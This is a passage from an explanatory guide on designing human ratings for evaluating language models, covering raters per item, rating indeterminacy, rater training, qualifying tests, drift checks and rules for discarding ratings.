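|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 25% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 6% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 30 | 0.09 | under 0.1% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.05 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

When people are evenly divided on an item, three raters will still all agree about a quarter of the time. The usual panel of three to five raters therefore can't reliably identify controversial items. Even with 100 raters, the 95% margin of error around an even split is about 10 percentage points.

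### Simulating the choice between items and raters

Few datasets have enough ratings per item to test different designs directly, so Pandita and colleagues built a simulator. They studied models that predict how people would label an item, as an automatic safety grader does. The aim is to find out which of two models comes closer to the human ratings.

The simulator works as follows:

1. Fit a statistical model to a real dataset, to describe how opinion divides on different items.
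2. Draw N items and K human responses to each.
3. Draw K responses to each item from model A, which answers exactly as the human population does, and K from model B, which has some noise added.
4. Score both models against the human responses, and test whether A's lead is larger than chance would explain (p < 0.05).

Since A is better by design, a good plan detects its lead with few ratings. The researchers tried totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to 500 raters per item. Besides DICES, they used 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity, the D3code collection of offensiveness ratings from people in 21 countries, and 2,000 tweets about jobs.

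The results depend on how the models are scored. Plurality accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation measures how far the model's distribution of answers is from the human one. On a yes/no question, it is the difference between the model's share of yes answers and the human share. The table gives the smallest total number of ratings needed to detect A's lead, and the number of raters per item that worked best with that total. The last column gives the number of raters per item that produced the narrowest confidence interval for total variation.

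| Dataset (answer options) | Plurality accuracy | Total variation | Narrowest interval, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (2) | 2,500 ratings, 1 rater | 1,000 ratings, 120 raters | 5 raters |
| DICES (3) | 1,000 ratings, 1 rater | 500 ratings, 80 raters | 7 raters |
| D3code (2) | 2,500 ratings, 2 raters | 1,000 ratings, 140 raters | 7 raters |
| Jobs, point of view (5) | 250 ratings, 1 rater | 250 ratings, 40 raters | 8 raters |
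| Jobs, job changes (12) | 500 ratings, 100 raters | 250 ratings, 240 raters | 1 rater |

For accuracy, one or two raters per item were enough on four of the five datasets. The fifth has twelve answer options, and with that many, a few ratings often don't show which option is most popular. The same pattern appeared in artificial data where one answer was more common than the others. There, the best number of raters for accuracy was 1 with two options, 10 with five and 80 with twelve.

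More raters are better when the metric is total variation, because it compares distributions and a small panel estimates a distribution poorly. If a model correctly predicts that opinion is evenly split, the share of yes answers among three raters will still differ from the prediction by 0.25 on average. The average difference falls to 0.12 with ten raters and 0.04 with a hundred. With few raters, this random error hides much of the difference between a good model and a slightly worse one.

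### Why the simulations do not give a general rule

Korn and Welty (2026), two members of the team, summarize the research for a wider audience in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They compare the choice between more items and more raters per item to asking 1,000 people to try one meal each at a restaurant or asking 20 people to try the same 50 meals. They conclude that three to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. They add that more items are generally better when only the majority answer matters, a qualification that people can easily omit when they repeat the main finding.

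Even for total variation, a team that wants to detect a difference between models may prefer more raters per item than a team that wants to report its size precisely. On DICES, the smallest budget sufficient to detect a difference had 80 raters per conversation, but seven raters gave the narrowest confidence interval. The two criteria can disagree because, within a fixed budget, adding raters leaves fewer items, which widens the interval, but it can also make the measured gap between the models larger. For accuracy, a single rater gave the narrowest interval on every dataset, while KL divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, had its narrowest intervals with 80 to 100 raters.

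One set of simulations, based on the toxicity data, shows how often A came out ahead when the total stayed at 2,500 ratings:

| Raters per item | Items | A ahead on accuracy | A ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

One rater per item was clearly best on accuracy. With ten items, many of the runs that A did not win were probably ties. On total variation, one rater per item did about as well as 250, and ten raters did worse than either. With one rater, accuracy and total variation are the same measure. If a model and a person each give one answer, total variation is 0 when the answers match and 1 when they don't. One rater per item can identify the better model here, but the score doesn't show how opinion divides on any item.

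The smallest budgets also cover very few items. With 80 raters per conversation, 500 ratings cover only six conversations, and with 240 raters per tweet, 250 ratings cover one tweet. This can work in a simulation where B is a noisy copy of A. Real models usually differ in what they are good at, and six conversations are too few for choosing a safety grader. The number of raters per item may be reasonable, but the total number of ratings is too low for a real comparison.

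K sets the number of responses from each model as well as the number of human ratings, so some of the benefit of a larger K may come from sampling the models more often, which is much cheaper than hiring raters. Pandita and colleagues tested only one kind of noise, and they did not check their recommendations on newly collected ratings because that would have cost more than their laboratory could afford.

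### Numeric ratings and raters who score many items

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) used the same approach for numeric ratings in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* and found that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many measures. They fitted their simulator to seven datasets, mostly about toxic or hateful language. One of their measures was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean score for an item and the human mean. With 1,000 items, detecting a difference in this measure took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings.

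For a fixed total number of responses, Homan and colleagues often got the best results with as many as 100 responses per item. They report the opposite for "wins", the share of items on which one model is closer to the human mean than the other. A small change in either model's score often leaves the winner on an item unchanged, so extra raters add less. Their results only partly support this. With a medium difference between the models, wins also did best with 100 responses per item on six of the seven datasets. With a larger difference, the best number for wins ranged from 1 to 50. The seventh dataset, a collection of hate speech ratings, needed only five to ten responses at the medium difference and a single one at the larger difference for two of the three measures.

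Both simulators treat ratings of different items as unrelated, as if each person rated only one item. The same team dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026). They resampled real ratings and kept track of who had given them. In the toxicity data, the same people rated comments in batches of 20, so one severe group could lower the scores of a whole batch. Keeping these batches together raised the total number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 for plurality accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for mean absolute error.

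On DICES, where every rater rated every conversation, tracking the raters did not change most of the required rating totals. But for mean absolute error, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100. Tracking had a larger effect when the two models were closer in quality. The total needed for the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, rose from 5,000 to 50,000. Plurality accuracy needed 25,000 ratings without tracking, but with tracking, 50,000 ratings, the largest total tested, were not enough.

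These results also weaken the rule that one rater per item is enough for accuracy. On DICES, the smallest sufficient total for accuracy was 5,000 ratings with 40 raters per conversation, compared with 1,000 ratings with one rater per conversation in the earlier simulations. The two papers model the human ratings and B's errors differently, so the best design depends on those assumptions as well as on the measure. A team that has a few hundred ratings of its own, and knows who gave them, should run a simulation on those before adopting a number from either paper.

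### When one person finds two answers reasonable

Opinion can also be divided within one person. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* deals with raters who consider several answers reasonable but have to choose one. This matters for developers selecting a language model to grade outputs. They usually collect several human ratings per item, reduce them to a single "gold" label, and choose the model that matches it most often.

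Suppose 20% of raters think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for an output, 50% think only "not toxic" is, and 30% would accept either. If the last group splits evenly when it has to choose, 35% of raters say "toxic", and the gold label is "not toxic". Yet half of the raters consider "toxic" reasonable. A developer who wants to block anything that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic should block this output.

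Suppose that 35% of raters accept only "toxic" for another output, 65% accept only "not toxic", and nobody accepts both. The forced answers are the same as before, but this output should pass the filter. Adding raters would not distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same split however many people answer. The paper proves that the reasonable answers can be recovered from forced choices only if the instructions and options settle every such case.

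A model grader may therefore score poorly because it handles doubtful cases differently from people. If a model assessed the first output exactly as the raters did but always chose "toxic" when both labels seemed reasonable, it would label it "toxic" 50% of the time instead of 35%. Another model could match the gold labels more often but be a worse guide to what people find acceptable.

The researchers tested this on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. In the published version, which covers nine commercial models, the standard method selected graders that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by comparing "response sets" (all the answers a rater considers reasonable). In an earlier version's toxicity example, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first of eight models against the gold labels and Mistral Small ranked second to last. Against the response sets,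 Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% less consistent with human decisions about what to block. Newer models have replaced both, but developers still use the standard method.

The proof shows that gold labels can mislead, but the size of the effect is uncertain because nobody asked the human raters for response sets. The researchers reconstructed these sets by assuming that some share of people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. In the toxicity example, Mistral Small becomes the best grader only if at least 30% of the people who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". If none of them would, Claude Sonnet 3.5 is the best choice. The researchers consider 30% plausible because the two models that matched people best had estimated shares of 32% and 44%. But three other models had shares of 4% to 11%, and none of these estimates comes from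 human raters.

The simplest remedy is to write instructions that cover doubtful cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it when both yes and no are reasonable. Otherwise, raters can mark every answer they find reasonable, called a response set, though this may take more effort. A team that already has forced choices can collect both forced choices and response sets for a small sample, then use the sample to estimate response sets for the remaining items. In the experiments, a sample of 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. If only forced choices are available, the researchers recommend comparing the full distributions of answers instead of the gold labels.

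### When one rating per item is still enough

The case for one rating per item applies to estimating a system's average score. Riley and colleagues tested it on rankings of translation systems, and the formula for the best number of raters minimizes the error of the same kind of average. Even if p differs from item to item, one rating of each item gives an unbiased estimate of the average p. The simulations that favor 80 or 100 raters mostly use measures that require a good estimate for every item, so they don't contradict the results for averages.

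| What the team wants to know | Ratings per item |
|---|---|
| The average share of "unsafe" ratings for a system | 1 |
| How often two people disagree about the system's answers | 2 |
| The split on one item, with a standard error of at most 0.10 | 25 |
| The split on one item, with a standard error of at most 0.05 | 100 |

Two ratings per item are enough to measure average disagreement because two randomly chosen people disagree about an item with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who object to it. This probability is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% for chatbot A, where a fifth of people object to each answer, and 0% for chatbot B, where everyone objects to the same fifth of answers. Two ratings on each of 500 items would estimate the 32% with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. These thousand ratings can distinguish the two chatbots, although one rating per item would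 give both the same score.

They would not show whether the same people object to A's answers each time. To find that out, the team has to have each rater judge many of A's answers and record who gave each rating. Comparing the average ratings of different groups of people also takes many raters from each group, but not many ratings per item.

Comparing groups on a single item is much harder. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another call a particular answer unsafe. With ten raters from each group, the standard error of the difference is 0.22, which is larger than the difference itself (0.20). With 60 from each, about what DICES could provide for two equal groups, the standard error falls to 0.09, just small enough to detect the difference. Someone who tested all 350 conversations would also expect about 18 "significant" differences by chance if the groups did not differ.

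A team that needs both an overall average and the split of opinion on some prompts can divide its budget. With 3,000 ratings, it could collect one rating for each of 2,000 prompts and 50 for each of 20 others. Fifty ratings give a standard error of 0.07 when opinion is evenly split. The team should choose the 20 prompts at random or by topic before any ratings arrive. If it waits to see which prompts the first three raters disagree on, it will miss a quarter of those on which opinion is evenly split.

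## Training and qualifying raters

More ratings make an average more precise, but they don't settle what the raters are judging. If raters understand the task differently, their average mixes answers to different questions. Teams therefore train raters before the main work begins, usually with some of these steps:

| Step | What raters do | Rater noise it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Written guidelines | Read what each score means and how to treat awkward cases | Reactions to particular items that come from different readings of the task |
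| Scored examples | Study items that experts have scored, with reasons | Severity, and readings that the guidelines left open |
| Independent practice | Score new items alone | Slips and inconsistency from inexperience |
| Feedback | Compare their scores with the experts' | Severity and mistaken reactions to particular items |
| Qualifying test | Continue only if they score well enough | All kinds, because the noisiest people leave |
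| Drift checks | Rescore known items during the work | Changes in severity over time |

The practice ratings normally stay out of the results.

Raters described as "trained" in a published paper may have had very little training. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of language-processing research, counts raters as trained if a paper mentions practice rounds, calibration sessions, or even just previous use of the annotation tool.

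### Written guidelines

When raters disagree because a rule is missing, adding the rule can end the disagreement. The examination board would have had to decide whether the missing citation was a minor flaw or disqualifying, because averaging the Thai examiners' marks could not settle that.

Even long guidelines can leave the most important standard undefined. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) evaluated systems that generate research questions in astronomy. A non-expert and a professional annotation team each read abstracts of later papers and labeled 90 questions as answered, partially addressed, posed again but still open, or not addressed. They also judged whether later work supported each question's premise. The instructions included an ordered decision procedure and worked examples, but the two raters chose the same label only 41 to 44% of the time,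 and kappa was 0.17 for both judgments.

The instructions counted a question as answered if later evidence "substantially" answered it, but did not specify how much evidence that takes. The non-expert labeled 9 questions "not addressed", and the professional team labeled 24. Mao attributes the difference to the labels rather than the raters' diligence. This is plausible, but with only two raters who differed in expertise, it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement better instructions would remove.

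Adding raters does not resolve a disagreement about what a label means. Suppose half of all raters call a question answered only after a decisive test, and the other half accept strong evidence. If the evidence is strong but not decisive, the share of "answered" labels approaches 50% as the panel grows. If another team recruits three strict raters for every lenient one, the same question gets 25%. Both figures depend on who took part, even though all the raters may agree about the evidence.

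Mao recommends using fewer labels, defining them by conditions that raters can check, and measuring how well raters agree before using the labels to test a model grader. For instance, the label "answered" could require a later paper whose measurements decide between the explanations named in the question. Raw agreement needs careful interpretation because merging labels can raise it even if raters understand the task no better. Asking raters to explain their disagreements is more useful than aiming for a particular kappa.

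### Scored examples and frame-of-reference training

Even clear definitions may be too abstract. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of search dog handlers, concludes that a written list of benchmarks was not enough for at least some raters and suggests letting them see and discuss examples of each level.

Personnel psychologists have studied this kind of training in detail, because employers want managers to judge staff by the same standard. In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training, in which raters learn a shared standard from scored examples. Versions differ, but a typical session goes like this:

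1. The trainer explains each quality that raters will score and which behavior counts toward it.
2. The group discusses examples of strong, average and weak performance.
3. Each trainee rates a new example and justifies the rating.
4. The trainer reveals the experts' scores, and the group discusses the differences.

For language models, the qualities might be accuracy and clarity, and the examples would be outputs with expert scores and explanations.

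Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found that this training makes ratings more accurate, which usually means closer to experts' scores. Woehr and Huffcutt's *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994) found that trained raters were on average 0.83 standard deviations more accurate than untrained raters (d = 0.83), and *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) found a difference of 0.50. If accuracy is normally distributed, the average trained rater is more accurate than 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and 69% by the second.

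The lower estimate is probably the better guide, since the later analysis included over four times as many studies. The accuracy measures used may also explain part of the gap, according to Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*. Roch and colleagues found that some measures improved more than others. Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts', was among the most improved. Scoring consistently low does not change a correlation, so the training seems to correct misjudgments of particular cases as well as severity.

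The effect could be smaller for ratings of language model outputs. In many of these experiments, people watch a video of someone at work and rate the performance afterwards, so some of the benefit may come from noticing and remembering the right behavior. A person rating a written answer can reread it. The experiments also favor the training, because researchers score trainees against the same expert standard they were taught.

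Rater error training warns people about habits such as leniency or letting one impression influence every score. It reduces these habits, but Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report that it can also make ratings less accurate. Stamovlis (1990) notes in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* that it can introduce new biases. Someone who hears only that they are too generous may start marking down good work, so it is safer to show them what a 7 looks like.

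### Practice and feedback

McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tested the parts of frame-of-reference training separately, with a more rigorous control group than in earlier studies. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback increased the gain. The training content made raters agree more, but not rate more accurately than the control group. Some of the benefit that earlier studies credited to a shared standard may therefore have come from practice.

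Giving feedback on many ratings takes a lot of expert time. *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (Attali, 2020) proposes a way to reduce this time when scoring written test answers. A group of raters scores and comments on selected answers as part of its normal work. The other raters then score the same answers and immediately see a summary of the group's scores and comments. In two experiments, feedback on about a quarter of the answers made newly trained raters more accurate. A form listing an answer's strengths and weaknesses worked at least as well as a written explanation. But any mistake the group shares will reach everyone else, so a team should choose the group carefully.

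A trainer can use a Rasch model to find ratings to discuss. In *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training*, the model identified several trainees who rated particular crews inconsistently, and the trainer could then ask them for their reasons.

In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) used much of this sequence to evaluate language models that respond to people seeking mental-health support. Three clinical experts defined 20 features to score, such as how directive a response is. The raters, seven graduate students, scored a calibration set independently, discussed their disagreements in a workshop, and then scored independently again. The raters the team kept matched the experts' scores 78.8% of the time, counting adjacent scores as matches on six features.

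A second round like this is a fair test of training only if it includes items that nobody discussed in the workshop. Otherwise raters may remember the answers without having learned the standard.

Raters can still disagree after training. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management. After several rounds of calibration, their kappas were still only 0.45 to 0.64. When more training no longer improves agreement, evaluators have to reduce the remaining noise by averaging several ratings.

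### Qualifying tests

A qualifying test reduces noise by keeping out people who have not learned the standard. In essay scoring, for example, candidates may have to match the correct score exactly on at least 25 of 50 essays, with no more than two scores off by more than a point. A longer test separates strong and weak raters more reliably. With 50 essays, someone who normally matches 60% of scores would reach 25 matches about 94% of the time, and someone who normally matches 40% would do so about 10% of the time.

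In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) tried to find reliable summary raters on Mechanical Turk. They accepted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The workers studied examples of six qualities, such as faithfulness to the article, and explained the instructions in their own words. They then gave yes/no judgments of all six qualities for three summaries, and the researchers compared these judgments with their own. An attention check in the test told workers to ignore the task and select particular answers.

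| Stage | Workers remaining |
|---|---|
| Started the qualifying task | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made no more than one mistake on the test | 26 |
| Finished ten longer tasks | 12 |

The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers. Such a strict test also excludes good raters. Someone who is right 90% of the time has only a 45% chance of making at most one mistake in 18 answers. The final stage mainly tested stamina, since workers passed by completing all ten tasks.

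The researchers then gave the 12 qualified workers and 276 unscreened workers a new task, comparing the content of summaries. Eight of the 12 finished it within a week, and their alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for the unscreened workers. If alpha is close to single-rating reliability and the raters' errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that one screened rating is about as reliable as the average of 13 unscreened ones.

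The screened workers agreed with each other but not with experts. On a sample of 50 questions, their median scores had a rank correlation of 0.03 with the experts' scores. The 95% interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be zero or quite strong. GPT-4's scores correlated with the same expert scores at 0.83, which suggests that the experts' scores were more than noise. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a check for correctness to the screening.

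These results describe one crowd market in 2023, but newer studies still screen raters in similar ways. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), 230 people from Prolific, an online recruitment platform for studies, took a qualifying task in which they marked passages in texts. The researchers selected 50 of them, and 45 took part. Before that, seven of the team's own annotators had marked the same 12 texts. Their average F1 score for agreement was only 0.44, where 1 means identical markings, so a test with one correct answer per text would be hard to justify for this task.

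The choice of test questions also determines which raters pass. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) used a test that closely resembled the real task of checking facts in summaries. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used four questions on which pilot raters had agreed strongly. Clear cases like these can identify raters who have misunderstood the task, but they don't show how raters will handle borderline cases. Borderline cases make a poor test if only one answer counts as correct, because raters with a reasonable minority view will fail.

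### What shared calibration items can reveal

Calibration items, which every rater scores, can reveal problems with the rating protocol as well as with individual raters. In the WMT sets that Knowles and Lo studied, 8 to 17 people per language pair scored the items on a slider from 0 to 100.

Some raters used the scale as if it had only a few steps. One English–Japanese rater gave 53 of 100 scores between 98 and 100, 31 between 66 and 69, and 14 between 31 and 34. These clusters match tick marks that divided the slider into six equal parts. In earlier years the tick marks divided it into four parts, and raters with this habit clustered their scores around those marks instead. The instructions did not say whether to use the whole range or stay near the marks, so both approaches were reasonable. Clearer instructions might remove this difference, although Knowles and Lo caution that raters'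 preferences could persist.

The raters also disagreed about which translations were better. Among the English–Japanese raters, the rank correlation between two people's scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.69. The median correlation was 0.48 for English–Czech and 0.14 for English–Chinese. Knowles and Lo warn that using these figures to keep only raters who agree with each other could remove valid differences, such as those between speakers of different dialects. It is better to find out why a rater disagrees before excluding them.

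They also suggest choosing calibration items deliberately, so that the set includes both good and bad translations. A random set may contain few bad ones, and the organizers would then learn little about how raters judge them.

### Checking for drift

Raters may score differently after they qualify because they get tired, forget the examples or become stricter after seeing many good outputs. This drift can distort a comparison if raters score one system's outputs early and another's late. Showing all the systems' outputs in random order prevents most of this distortion.

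Knowles and Lo found little sign of drift. They compared each rater's scores on the calibration set with their later scores, and the range and general pattern usually stayed similar. This is weak evidence, because they compared the distributions by eye and the later scores were for different translations. If a rater became stricter but the later translations were better, the distribution could look unchanged.

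A better check for drift is to mix some calibration items into later work and compare each rater's old and new scores. This requires enough repeated items to distinguish drift from ordinary inconsistency. If the difference between a rater's two scores for the same item has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the average difference over 32 items has a standard error of 0.25, which is just small enough to detect a drift of half a point.

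The team should compare each rater's new scores with the original scores as well as with other raters' new scores, because raters who have all become stricter will still agree. A rater who has drifted can study the scored examples again, and the team can rescore the affected items.

### When training teaches everyone the same mistake

Training makes raters judge more alike, so it can also correlate their errors. If the trainer prefers long answers and the scored examples reflect that preference, all the raters may learn to overrate long answers. They will then agree more but may be less accurate.

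Suppose that untrained raters have an error variance of 3 and no shared bias. Training lowers the variance to 1 but teaches everyone to score long answers one point too high. The average squared error for long answers is then:

| Raters | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The training helps a team that uses one rater per item but harms a team that uses five, because averaging five ratings could have removed most of the original noise. Measures of agreement would improve without revealing this harm. For example, with a true-score variance of 2, single-rating reliability would appear to rise from 0.40 to at least 0.67.

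Raters are worth training even if training gives them shared biases, because untrained people share biases too, including a preference for long answers, and may not be judging the same thing. Some of the agreement that training produces is also correct, as when examiners all deduct three marks for a missing citation because the examination board's rules require it.

Several precautions make a shared mistake less likely. More than one expert should score the training examples independently before discussing them, and the examples should include good short answers and bad long ones. Raters should also learn the reasons for each score, so they can object to a bad one. If the budget allows, different trainers can prepare two groups of raters, who then score some of the same items. A difference between the groups' average scores can reveal a bias that one trainer passed on, but not one that both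 trainers share.

Finding such a bias requires scores that do not come from the people who designed the training. Badawi and colleagues kept the experts who designed the scoring scheme separate from the raters who applied it. But those experts also prepared the training material and the reference scores, so the 78.8% match measures how well the raters learned the experts' standard, not whether that standard is right.

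For factual accuracy, a team can insert known errors into some answers or have outside specialists check every claim. Trained and untrained raters then score these answers without seeing the results of the check. The team should compare the spread and average error of each group's scores, separately for long and short answers. If training narrows the spread but increases the average error, the raters have learned a bias. If a panel's average typically misses the outside score by one point, the team can use 100 long answers to estimate the panel's average error on such answers to within about 0.2 points.

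Questions of taste have no external standard to check ratings against, so training should explain the question and the scale but leave the preference to the raters.

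## Discarding ratings: warm-up periods, attention checks and outlier rules

Even trained and qualified raters give some ratings that a team may want to discard, such as those given before the rater got used to the task or without reading the answer. Every exclusion leaves less data, and some make the raters look more reliable without making the scores more accurate.

### Warm-up periods

During a warm-up period, or burn-in, the team collects each rater's first ratings but leaves them out of the results, because people may need to see a range of outputs before their standards settle.

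Suppose that one rater scores 40 outputs of a system and that the first five scores are all too high by δ. Let σ be the standard deviation of single ratings around the system's average, counting differences between items as well as rater noise. The early scores raise the average of all 40 by 5δ/40, or δ/8. Discarding them removes this bias but increases the variance of the average from σ²/40 to σ²/35. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so discarding lowers it only if

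(δ/8)² + σ²/40 > σ²/35

This is true when δ exceeds about 0.48σ. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the early scores must be off by more than 0.72 points.

With ten raters who all share the shift, the bias is still δ/8 but the variance is ten times smaller, so the threshold falls to 0.15σ, or 0.23 points in the example. A warm-up period is most useful in large studies where all raters start out too generous or all start out too harsh. If some start high and others low, their shifts partly cancel, and the threshold for the typical shift stays at 0.48σ. If early ratings are more erratic but not shifted, discarding them helps only when their variance is more than about 2.1 times that of later ratings.

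A warm-up period is less necessary for comparing systems. Suppose the 40 outputs come equally from systems A and B, in a random order drawn separately for each rater. On average, each system has 2.5 of the first five outputs, so both systems' averages rise by δ/8 and the difference between them stays the same. Five outputs cannot split evenly, but for one rater this adds an error of only about 0.11δ to the difference, compared with 0.32σ from ordinary noise. Discarding the early ratings improves the comparison only if δ exceeds about 1.1σ. Adding raters does not lower this threshold, because it reduces the error from uneven splits and the ordinary noise in the same proportion. If every rater saw A's outputs first, however, A's average would rise by δ/4 and B's would not change.

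The International Telecommunication Union, which sets broadcasting standards, recommends starting a viewer's first session with about five "dummy presentations", whose scores are discarded, and later sessions with about three. Its *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) also recommends a random order and sessions of at most half an hour.

Few evaluations of language models report a similar rule. The nearest equivalent is a set of practice items. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant scored answers to five practice questions and had to reach 80% agreement with experts before rating 620 responses from ten models. The practice items were left out of the data. Because they served as training as much as a warm-up, the study does not show the effect of leaving out the first ratings.

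Zhang and colleagues had qualified workers score 40 summaries each. When they left out each worker's first eight scores, agreement between pairs of workers barely changed. This is weak evidence, because agreement doesn't measure shifts that all the raters share.

People change as they work. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that annotators became faster over about their first 25 tweets, though this does not prove that their labels changed. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), annotators marked uses of "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate, and one of them grew more sensitive over time. The researchers kept the early labels and checked each batch separately. Uses marked annoying favored one alternative over the other more strongly than those marked legitimate, and for this annotator the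 difference was as large in the first batch as in the second.

A team that only wants to compare systems can usually shuffle the outputs and keep every rating. For absolute scores, adding about five separate practice items is better than discarding real ratings, because an item with only one rating drops out of the evaluation if that rating is discarded. The team can also show the early items again at the end, as in a drift check, to measure the shift. If the standard deviation is 1.4 points, as in the drift example, ten raters who each rescore five items give an estimate with a standard error of 0.2 points. That is nearly as large as the 0.23-point threshold, so a small pilot can rule out a large shift but cannot show whether a modest one matters.

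### Attention checks

Attention checks, which tell the rater which answer to select, detect people who click without reading. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, hid three checks among every 30 posts and excluded a participant's ratings for that set if they failed two.

Careful people miss checks too. Suppose that a careful rater misses 5% of them and that someone clicking at random on a five-point scale passes 20%. With three checks, two possible rules have these results:

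| Rule | Careful raters removed | Random clickers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Remove after one miss | 14% | 0.8% |
| Remove after two misses | 0.7% | 10% |

The lenient rule is usually the better choice if most raters are careful. More checks would catch more of the remaining clickers.

An annotator can also pay attention and still judge poorly. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in German TikTok comments, required annotators to score at least 80% on attention checks. One annotator passed only two of the three checks in the qualifying test and was removed. Another passed the checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the other annotators on one of the two questions. An attention check cannot show whether such an annotator misunderstood the question or held an unusual view.

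Passing an attention check doesn't show that a person is answering, since *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites experiments in which language models passed such checks almost perfectly. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* therefore prohibited AI use, blocked known browser agents and flagged participants who selected and copied a post's text. Some people select text to keep their place while reading, so a flag justifies a closer look but doesn't prove AI use.

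### Items with known answers

Known-answer items look like ordinary items, but the team has already established the correct score. For example, the team might insert an arithmetic error into an answer. These items can identify raters who read carefully but have misunderstood the task. Like qualifying questions, they work best for facts and clear violations of the instructions, not for matters of opinion.

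*The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025), a study of language models that talk with people who have post-traumatic stress disorder, filtered human raters by comparing their scores with a language model's. The model scored the empathy of each reply three times, and the average became the "gold" score. This is a poor standard for people's sense of empathy. It would be especially harmful when human ratings are used to check a model grader, because removing people who disagree with a model makes models' scores look closer to people's than they are.

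Raters can also be screened by asking them to explain their choices. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a collection of preferences between model responses, put attention tests in 9.4% of the tasks in a ten-task training phase and audited written justifications. The team removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in text or seemed to be using AI. Checking explanations can reveal careless work that would not be visible from clicks alone, but it may also penalize good raters who write poorly.

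### Time limits

A minimum completion time excludes people who could not have read the material, and a maximum excludes those who left in the middle. *The Pursuit of Empathy* kept only surveys completed in 10 to 75 minutes, which removed 9 of 151.

Timing is most convincing as evidence when the team compares it with the length of the text. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, one qualified worker agreed unusually poorly with the others, and click records showed that this worker had submitted most tasks in less time than the researchers estimated it took to read the article. Removing this worker raised alpha from 0.396 to 0.454. The rise proves little, because removing the person who agrees least nearly always raises agreement. The timing is better evidence, but the researchers assumed a reading speed of 130 words per minute, which is slow for silent reading. At that speed, a 390-word article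 takes three minutes, and many careful people would finish sooner.

Raters also speed up over their first few dozen items as they learn the task, so a fixed minimum time based on their early pace could wrongly flag them later. Maximum times mostly flag slow readers and people who were interrupted, whose ratings may be good.

### Removing raters who disagree

Disagreement with other raters can reveal cheating. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), eight workers labeled each Reddit submission by its stance on Brexit. Agreement on the first two batches was 0.746 and 0.710, below the expected level of about 0.80. The researchers found that several busy workers were labeling at random or following a fixed pattern. They scored workers by how often they matched the majority of the other seven, removed the worst and had the work redone. Agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908.

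Some of that gain must reflect better work, since the researchers had found independent signs of cheating. But both values are well above the 0.80 that they expected from honest workers. Selection may explain part of the difference, because the researchers chose whom to remove based on agreement, the same measure they then reported.

Selecting raters by how well they agree can make even random ratings look reliable. Suppose ten people guess at random on 100 yes/no items. A given pair will agree on about 50 items, with a standard deviation of 5, but the pair that agrees most often, out of the 45 possible pairs, will agree on about 61 by chance. A team that kept only those two raters would report a kappa of about 0.22, although their ratings contain no information. On 100 new items, the same two people would agree on about 50 again. A team that selects raters by agreement should therefore measure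 the agreement it reports on items it didn't use for the selection.

Removing single ratings has a similar effect. Suppose that three raters score each item with independent, normally distributed errors, and that the team discards whichever score is farther from the other two. The average gap between the two remaining scores is 60% smaller than between two scores picked at random, so agreement looks excellent. Accuracy gets worse:

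| Ratings used | Error variance, as a share of a single rating's |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.33 |
| Two picked at random | 0.50 |
| The two closest together | 0.64 |

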